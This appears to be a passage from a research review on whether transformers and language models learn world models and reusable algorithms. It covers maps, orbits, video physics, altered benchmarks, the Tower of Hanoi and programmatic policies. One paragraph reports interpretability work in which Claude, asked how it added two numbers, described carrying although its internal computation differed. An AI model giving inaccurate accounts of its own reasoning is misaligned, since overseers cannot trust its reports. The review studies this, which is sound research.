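Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly complete map inside the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current position from the model's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. In 200 test cases, they edited the activity to change this position to a different intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93 percent of cases, compared with none without the edit. A separate internal signal represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

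The model makes errors because its representation of the current intersection becomes weak late in a long route, when the destination is still far away. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, and when the pattern for the current one is weak, the model may choose a turn that would be legal at a different intersection. Training almost never included this situation because training routes typically began 9 turns from their destination. The map-drawing test used pairs of intersections a median of 32 turns apart.

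Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success with frequent detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The model had located both routes at the right intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

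The original study was therefore wrong to infer from this model's routes that its map was incoherent. But the study's warning about reliability holds, because researchers had to know the true position to make the repair, and many detours still failed. Like the looped transformers that failed at extreme lengths, the model had the right structure but could not always use it under new conditions.

The other two models did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the shortest-route model and 17.1 percent from the varied-traffic model. The varied-traffic model had trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route one, so more purposeful routes were not enough to produce a good map. Random walks include wrong turns and detours that an efficient driver avoids, and these rule out many false maps.

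Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, and it failed as soon as they forced it to make moves it would not have chosen. The version trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The championship dataset was also much smaller, at roughly 112,000 games, so the difference could be due to the variety of the training data, its quantity, or both.

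### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions explained over 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' next positions.

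They then applied a test that they call an *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task, instead of reading its internal activity:

1. Specify the state on which the true process depends. For a planet, this consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Create 100 small datasets. Each labels 100 points on various orbits with a number calculated from the state, using a different random formula for each dataset.
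3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, meaning that its training continues on the new task, and record each copy's predictions for the same new points.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of predictions.

If the network generalises from the state, each copy should give similar predictions for points with similar states. The orbit network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

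A more direct test used the force that the sun exerts on a planet. Newton's law makes it proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different laws. One was

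F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

in which the distance does not appear at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

Part of this failure is unsurprising, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. A network that sees only positions can't infer the mass and doesn't need it to predict the orbit. But the missing mass doesn't explain the poor results in our solar system, where Vafa and colleagues had rescaled the forces so that only the planet's position relative to the sun mattered. A network also implied a false law when it was trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their relative mass.

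### Kepler's model and Newton's

Part of the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that it learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of position from the symbols' internal vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distance that determines the force.

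Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates represented as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. They then used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
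| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 past positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. Two positions are too few to determine the ellipse but enough to estimate the planet's current velocity, and Newton's law then determines the next position. The same architecture therefore learned either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how many past positions it was given.

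The network with the longer record predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting many points averages out noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian model would predict accurately in radically new situations, but they did not test this. Nor did they edit the force inside the network to see whether its predictions changed. The sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on position, which made it easier to represent.

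### Physical laws in generated video

Video models have a harder version of the problem because they must also infer positions and speeds from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained such models from scratch on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. Given the first three frames, the models generated the rest. For constant motion, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reduced it.

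Results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. Each video in this test contained four of eight possible objects, and 60 of the 70 possible combinations were available for training. As the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible results on the other ten combinations fell from 67 to 10 percent. Uselis and colleagues' image networks also handled new combinations well after training on most of the possible ones.

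The errors outside the training range suggest that the models imitated the most similar training video. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn around. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. When features conflicted, colour had the most influence on which training videos a model followed, then size, velocity and shape.

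Newer work has found more physics in video models that start from broad pretraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six of them to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training objective included no physical laws, so the 5,206 training videos were the only source of physics. The best model, Wan, was also accurate in 60 of 63 cases where the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through.

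The most telling test concerns a small effect. A pendulum takes slightly longer to swing back and forth when it swings more widely:

period ≈ period of small swings × (1 + θ²/16)

where θ is the largest angle in radians. The exact formula makes the period 7.1 percent longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Five of the six models came closer to this behaviour than to a constant period, although such nonlinear effects made up only 0.74 percent of the lamps' squared displacement in training.

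Most of the models, however, showed the effect only after receiving two seconds of video of the swing. Given a single frame of a lamp at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced it, in three of four runs. Another model left the lamp frozen in mid-air when given the single frame, but produced a correct swing when given the two seconds of video. As with the taxi model, a failure to infer the current state had looked like a failure to learn the law.

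These results do not contradict those of Kang and colleagues, whose models had no broad pretraining and were tested on speeds and sizes absent from their training data. None of the six pretrained models could produce a normal swing before the extra training, so pretraining alone was not enough either. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it is still an open question whether a system can learn a true model of an environment just by watching video or must also act in it.

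### Broadly trained language models

Small networks trained on a single domain may also be weak evidence about language models trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor.

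This is weak evidence that the models lacked the law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The models may have known Newton's law without recognising that it applied. A model that recognised this could write the law as a short program and run it, whether or not its weights contained a similar program.

### From a decodable state to a reusable law

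Othello is a good test of whether a network can reuse what it has learned, because researchers can already read and edit the representation of the board inside networks trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to a larger transformer trained on such games. They randomly labelled every board 0 or 1 and fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 examples at a time. The network scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining had not helped.

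Fine-tuning the network on a natural question about the board, which player had more discs, gave the opposite result. The network was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for a transformer without pretraining.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. Two boards that differ by one disc can have opposite random labels, but a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give them the same answer. Counting discs, by contrast, uses the squares as the network already represents them.

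What a network can reuse also seems to depend on what its original task required. Reliably predicting legal Othello moves requires knowing the colours of the discs, so a network that has learned to predict these moves needs little further training to count the discs. A network with a long record of an orbit can predict the next position by continuing the ellipse, so it gains little from representing the force precisely. This fits Nayebi's result that an agent need not represent distinctions that earn it no reward. A network with a decodable state is therefore most likely to have also learned a reusable law when its training data leave no easier way to predict what comes next.

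## Language models on altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers who train a small network on orbits or street maps know exactly what its training data contained. They rarely know this about a language model trained on much of the web, so they cannot easily tell whether a test problem is new to it. To get around this, they can take a kind of problem the model solves well and change its surface details but not the procedure for solving it. For example, adding by carrying gives the right total whether the problem is about apples, euros or kiwis. A model that follows the procedure should do as well on the altered problems as on the originals, while a model that relies on resemblance to familiar problems should do worse.

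A drop in accuracy is evidence of poor generalisation only if the altered problem is no harder than the original, can be solved, and has a solution that fits within the model's output limit. Most arguments about these tests concern one of these conditions.

### Addition in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so you carry at nine instead of ten. 7 + 2 gives 0 and a carry, 2 + 6 + 1 gives 0 and another carry, and the answer is 100. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases. The table gives the percentage it got right.

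| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instruction to use base 9 correctly. When Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9, it was right 90 percent of the time.

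GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, and better in base 16 than in base 11. How often each base occurs in the training data explains these differences better than difficulty does, since programmers use bases 8 and 16, which makes them more common in text. Wu and colleagues note that other bases may be harder than base 10, because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. But by that reasoning, base 8 should be harder than base 9, and base 16 harder than base 11.

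The same pattern appeared in most of the study's other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 73.5 to 24.8 percent when the positions in a list were numbered from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, it fell only from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when the premises contradicted common sense. Scores on the altered tasks were usually well above chance, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. The last column of the table supports this, since sixteen examples, a tiny share of the 5,184 possible two-digit sums in base 9, more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy without any change to its weights. GPT-4 must have been able to apply something more general than stored answers, though it did so unreliably and needed a reminder.

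### School problems with new numbers and idle remarks

A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems. They turned 100 questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They made some versions harder by adding two conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and added an irrelevant remark to others. They tested 25 models, four of which are shown here with their percentages of correct answers.

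| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drops in score from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for any conclusion. Phi-3-mini's scores on the 50 altered sets had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so its original score is only about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that 21 of the 25 models did unusually well on the original questions, perhaps because those questions were in their training data. But all the models answered the same hundred original questions, and if these happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would have been higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede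 in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of one group of critics.

Extra conditions make a problem harder, so lower scores on those versions are expected. Errors on problems with irrelevant remarks are more interesting, because the remarks don't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

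The models appear to have learned a shortcut, which is to use every number in the problem. School problems seldom include a number the pupil doesn't need, so this rule works for nearly all training examples but fails when a number is irrelevant. Several models did not recover their accuracy when shown eight solved versions of the same question, none with an irrelevant remark.

However, some of the remarks could be read as relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well think the donation was meant to matter. When o1-preview left the donated items out of the comparison, it may have misinterpreted the question rather than made a mathematical error.

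Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. Their results fit this explanation better for the small models than for o1-preview, whose accuracy barely fell when the problems became longer. That model was among the first trained to write out long reasoning before answering.

### Written reasoning in models trained from scratch

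A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied it in models whose training data they controlled completely. Their tasks use two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

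| Test problems | Entirely correct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01 |
| Pair with one familiar and one new operation | 0 |
| Pair with only new operations | 0 |

The last two rows don't test reasoning, because a model trained only on replacing letters cannot work out what the symbol for the other operation means, and neither could a person. The second row is a fair test because the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations, leaving out only the pair that moves the first letter to the end twice.

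On the missing pair, the models also wrote the reasoning correctly every time but almost always gave a wrong answer. Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other wrote wrong steps but reached the right answers. The order does not affect the result, so a model that ignored it would still answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues take such mismatches as signs that the models reproduce patterns instead of drawing conclusions. At the least, fluent steps are poor evidence that a model used them to reach its answer.

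It is doubtful how far this applies to large language models. Training on three pairs of operations does little to teach a network that any operation can follow any other, just as SCAN did little to teach Lake and Baroni's networks to combine "jump" with "twice". Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, as Zhou and colleagues' transformers did after learning to count from a single length. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning two larger pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks. But they also found that a model quickly learned the missing kind of problem when such problems made up about 15 in every 100,000 examples in further training. It could hardly have learned so fast without already having a usable version of the operations.

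### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a short recursive rule gives that solution for any n. Researchers can therefore make the solution as long as they like by adding discs, without changing the rule.

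In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models trained to write long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move. They solved small towers almost perfectly, but accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and soon reached zero. Near the collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although their output limits allowed more. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

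The study and a reply to it both became famous within days. In the reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that a complete list of moves may not fit into the permitted output, and that some models stopped early and wrote that the list would be too long. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat provided, so models had scored zero on problems that cannot be solved. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the tower with 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke. Claude Opus had written most of it, and it contained many mistakes.

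The objection about the river puzzle was right, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes it too. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from their revised version, but models still mostly fail with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The limit on output length explains little of the collapse. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, it allows 12 or 13 discs, well above the number at which models collapse. With eight discs, models also make their first wrong move early, at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that two models whose answers were never cut off could solve the puzzle only up to roughly seven or eight discs.

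A duller explanation is that models know the procedure but sometimes slip. If each move has the same small chance of being wrong and one mistake spoils the solution, then the chance of success is

P(success) = (1 − error rate)^(number of moves)

| Discs | Moves | Success with 1% errors per move | Success with 0.1% errors per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
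| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

The first column of percentages already looks like a collapse, although the procedure is the same in every row. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises the study for passing over mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis it was testing, and the study should have ruled out this kind of explanation first. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, otherwise welcomes the study as a serious setback for language models, but acknowledges that many people also fail with eight discs.

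A constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. A person following the recursive rule might tire, but a taller tower would not usually make them go wrong sooner. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the collapse persisted when they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words.

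Later work has treated the puzzle mainly as a problem of carrying out many steps reliably. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides the work among many calls to language models. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake, roughly the length of the solution for 20 discs. A system has an even chance of completing a solution that long only if it makes no more than about one uncorrected error per 1.5 million moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy and has them write the position after every move, which separates a wrong choice of move from a mistake in updating the position.

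The Tower of Hanoi results are therefore better evidence of how well models execute an algorithm than of whether they know one. A program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs is fully an algorithmic representation, and the models of 2025 could write one. They may have remembered it, since textbook solutions are common on the web. But a model that writes such a program and has a computer run it will solve tall towers as well as short ones.

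None of the scores above comes from a leading model of 2026, so the same alterations may no longer cause the same failures.

### How language models add

A model's answers alone don't make clear how it adds, so some researchers have looked inside the model. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined individual neurons and found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single procedure. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of results with certain digits and results within a certain range. No such neuron can do a sum alone, but together they tend to give the correct answer the highest score.

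In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Claude uses two paths at once: one estimates roughly how large the sum is, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. The tracing captures only part of what happens inside the model, so there may be other paths.

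Neither mechanism resembles carrying or the circle that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. Yet two rough paths can combine into an exact method. Suppose the estimate always narrows the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, such as 88 to 97, and the other path gives the last digit, such as 5. Only 95 fits both. If this works for every pair of two-digit numbers, the combination is an algorithm for two-digit addition, whatever we call its parts.

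This method isn't a general algorithm for addition. With ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to within ten in several billion, and a path that could do that would already be doing nearly all of the addition. The difference between heuristics and the school method should therefore show on long numbers, especially when a carry runs through many digits. For instance, 4,999,997 + 2 is 4,999,999, but 4,999,997 + 5 is 5,000,002, so adding 5 instead of 2 changes every digit of the answer.

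A model that adds by recalling digit patterns should do worse in an unfamiliar base. Knowing that 7 and 2 make a number ending in 9 is useless in base 9, which has no digit 9, but the carrying procedure still works if the carry comes at nine instead of ten. Wu and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2 percent on two-digit sums to 83.4 percent on four-digit sums, and in base 9 it fell from 38.6 to 14.6 percent. These results are only suggestive, because nobody traced the neurons GPT-4 used for the sums.

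A model that writes out its working can add column by column. It then needs reliable heuristics only for the hundred sums of two single digits, with or without a carry, because the text can hold the carry for the next column. This is the rule children learn, with part of it in the model's weights and part in the text it writes. It would satisfy the mechanism claim, which allows the structure to lie in what a system writes while working. The mismatches reported by Zhao and colleagues show why researchers need to check that the model uses the text, which they can do by changing a written carry and seeing whether the next digit changes.

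### Proofs of open problems

Many researchers drew a broader conclusion from tests like these. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Bao and colleagues tested whether models up to GPT-4 could find a rule from a few examples. They concluded that such models "fail to grasp abstract patterns and learn causal mechanisms", and suggested guiding them along causal paths. The training claim goes further in its strong form, which is that a model trained on existing text can only return or rearrange what the text contains.

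The proofs that AI models found in 2026 for long-open mathematical problems count against this strong form, because the models could not have recalled proofs that did not exist. Even if the models combined known techniques, as mathematicians also do, a new combination that settles an old question is generalisation by any useful standard.

A weaker form of the training claim, that pretraining alone is not enough, could still be true. *Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts and not only for predicting text, also contributed to the proofs, as did long written reasoning and proof checkers. Proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, so they are the sort of outside symbolic system that models need according to the training claim. Nobody can say how much each ingredient contributed without experiments that remove one at a time.

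The proofs provide less evidence about the mechanism claim. A formal proof has explicit structure, since every line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. But the difficult part is choosing which line to try next, and it is unknown what a model represents internally when it chooses. It could be something like a mathematician's concepts, or a far larger bag of heuristics than the one for addition.

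Success at proofs also differs from reliability under a distribution shift. A model needs to produce only one correct proof, which a checker can find among thousands of failed attempts. Wu et al., Mirzadeh et al. and Shojaee et al. measured how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, which matters more when nobody can check the answer.

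## Programs compared with neural networks

A language model can avoid mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program instead of listing the moves. From 2018 onwards, several groups reported a similar advantage for agents that drive cars or cross mazes. Policies written as code kept working on new tracks and larger grids where neural networks failed. A 2025 re-examination attributed much of this advantage to differences between the agents other than the use of code or a neural network. The learned models that write the code also have limits.

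### A steering rule with three terms

A *programmatic policy* is an agent's decision rule written as a short program, usually in a small language designed for the task. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used such policies to drive a simulated racing car with 29 sensors. Their method found this steering rule:

steering = 0.97 × (0 − position now)
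+ 0.05 × (sum of 0 − position over the last five readings)
+ 49.98 × (previous position − position now)

The position is the car's distance from the middle of the track, whose edges are at −1 and 1. Suppose the last five readings are 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so the car is drifting outwards. The three terms come to −0.10, −0.02 and −0.50, and the car steers firmly back towards the middle. If the car had stayed at 0.10, the last term would be zero and the whole correction would be only −0.12.

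This rule uses one sensor. The network that Verma and colleagues compared with their programs received all 29 and had three layers of 600 units, plus some smaller ones. The network was faster on the training tracks, lapping the easier one in 54 seconds and the harder one in 110, compared with 62 and 159 for the programs. But it crashed on all four unseen tracks after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished every one. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that decision-tree policies fell between the network and the programs.

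In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a larger gap with Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, senses adjacent walls and handles markers. Their system, LEAPS, wrote programs for a 12 × 12 staircase and an 8 × 8 maze. The same programs got full marks on 100 × 100 versions, where none of the neural networks scored above 0.04 out of 1. The usual explanation is that a loop such as "climb a step until you reach the marker" doesn't depend on the size of the staircase. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) use the term *inductive generalisation* for the ability to handle tasks that need any number of repetitions. One of their tasks was to leave a tight parking space by driving back and forth.

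### Slower cars and narrower views

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, revisited these four papers. They suspected that the driving programs coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. The network's reward at each moment was

speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − distance from the middle)

where θ is the angle between the car and the track, and β was 1. A car that points straight ahead at a distance of 0.6 earns 0.4 per unit of speed, so going faster pays. With β = 0.5 it loses 0.1 per unit, so slowing down pays.

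Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5. Of the 13 that learned to complete the easier training track, 76 percent also completed one unseen track and 69 percent completed the other. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its unseen tracks. The cautious networks were slower than the program on the easier training track but faster on the harder one, so they did not give up all their speed for safety. Training was unreliable, however, as 17 of 30 networks never learned the easier track and 11 of 15 never learned the harder one.

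The re-examination did not cover one advantage of the programs, their performance with blocked sensors. Verma and colleagues had also blocked the two sensors their programs depend on, at random, half the time. On the easier track, the program then drove 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

Rajabpour and colleagues changed the network's input for Karel, giving a small network the same local view as the programs, together with its own last action. The last action matters because a staircase can look the same on the way up and on the way down. The table gives average scores on 100 × 100 grids after training on small ones. The recurrent network, from the original study, also had the local view.

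| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Get through a maze | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Clear every cell of markers | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The original study also included a network that saw the whole grid, and it scored 0 on the large staircase and maze. Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain this network from scratch on the large grid because its input size depends on the grid size, so the score is weak evidence about generalisation.

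The small network's success is less surprising given how few inputs it can receive. The local view consists of four yes-or-no facts: whether the way is clear ahead, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker underfoot. With five possible last actions, that makes about 80 inputs. Nearly all of those that arise on a large grid probably arise on a small one too, so the network's inputs are hardly out of distribution even when the grid is. A table with 80 entries, consulted at every step, could follow the wall of a maze of any size, and such a table is a complete algorithm. The result is therefore compatible with the mechanism claim. It counts against the training claim's requirement for a symbolic system, because an ordinary network learned the procedure once somebody had removed the distracting inputs. The designers of the programming language had already removed them for the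 programs.

Neither the programs nor the networks did better overall on the parking task. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks solved all 100 test cases, but the average success rate was 16 percent for the programs and 18 percent for the networks.

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the paper, concludes that uncontrolled experimental factors caused much of the reported gap.

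### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need a data structure that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. *Breadth-first search* solves it with a queue. It takes the oldest cell from the queue, adds that cell's unvisited neighbours to the end, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The expectation is consistent with Delétang and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks could reverse long strings only when they had a stack or tape.

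A recurrent network trained on 20 × 20 mazes of this kind scored 0.09 on mazes of that size and 0.11 on 100 × 100 mazes. After 21 rounds, FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly proposes improved programs, produced breadth-first search, which scored 1.00 on both sizes.

The comparison has the same flaw that the paper found in earlier work. The published program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, whereas the task as described lets an agent sense only the cells around it. Breadth-first search is also a standard textbook algorithm, so the language model's pretraining data most likely included it. If so, pretraining supplied the algorithm, and the symbolic part of the system only had to run and score it.

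### Transformers that write formulas

A system that has learned to write programs may also fail when a task needs a program unlike those it learned from. In the last row of the Karel table, the task is to clear every cell of markers. On small grids, LEAPS scored only 0.45 at this task, against 0.90 for a network that saw the whole grid. A program that solves the task does exist, since Trivedi and colleagues wrote one by hand, but it is longer and more complex than most of the random programs on which they had trained LEAPS.

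In *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) measured a related weakness in transformers that write formulas. Developers pretrain these models on large numbers of random formulas, each paired with points computed from it. Given points from an unknown formula, the model then writes the formula, which is much quicker than searching for it. Voigt and colleagues used 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, and changed the range of the input values. The table gives the percentage of formulas each method recovered exactly.

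| Method | Whole pretraining range | Smaller part of that range | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeSymReS, pretrained | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer, pretrained | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| TPSR, pretrained, then search | 35 | 32 | 6 |
| PySR, search only | 45 | 44 | 40 |
| Fitting a polynomial | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The formulas were the same in all three columns, so the collapse came from unfamiliar numbers and not from unfamiliar mathematics.

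A wrong formula can look right near the data. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is qE. Given points from a small part of its pretraining range, a model called E2E returned

1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³

which is close to qE for small values. At q = E = 20 it gives 740 instead of 400. The computer evaluates this formula as exactly as it would the right one.

Voigt and colleagues also trained two versions of their own model, one with raw inputs and one with *standardised* inputs, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The raw version recovered 35, 37 and 9 percent of the formulas in the three conditions, and the standardised version recovered 23, 26 and 23 percent. Standardisation removed the collapse in this experiment, but it lowered scores on familiar ranges, and the results were still well below those of PySR. Voigt and colleagues argue that it is no solution,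 because the model is still limited to the shapes in its pretraining data.

The model was also much better at recovering formulas it had already seen. About half of a set of 119 physics formulas occurred in its pretraining data, and these made up 82.6 percent of the ones it recovered. Since it recovered about half of the set, it must have found roughly 80 percent of the familiar formulas and 18 percent of the new ones. Length may explain part of that difference, because the pretraining data consisted of small formulas and the new ones were probably longer.

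### New behaviour and new structure

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, three of the same researchers (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) then varied the programs themselves. They listed about 7 million small arithmetic programs with one input and up to six operations. They gave a transformer 1,000 input-output pairs, and it had to write a program that reproduced them all.

The study measured the distance between programs in two ways, by the structure of their code and by the shape of the graphs of their functions. For example, x + x and (x × x + x × x)/x have different structures but behave identically wherever both are defined. For each measure, training used programs from the central 80 percent, and testing used new programs from both that region and the outer 20 percent.

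| What was unfamiliar | Correct on familiar kinds (%) | Correct on unfamiliar kinds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Structure | 18.8 | 13.0 |

The model succeeded about 30 percent less often on programs with new structure, but no less often on those with new behaviour. The drop is hard to interpret because programs with unusual structures may simply be harder to find. The study did not include a model trained on such programs, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to novelty.

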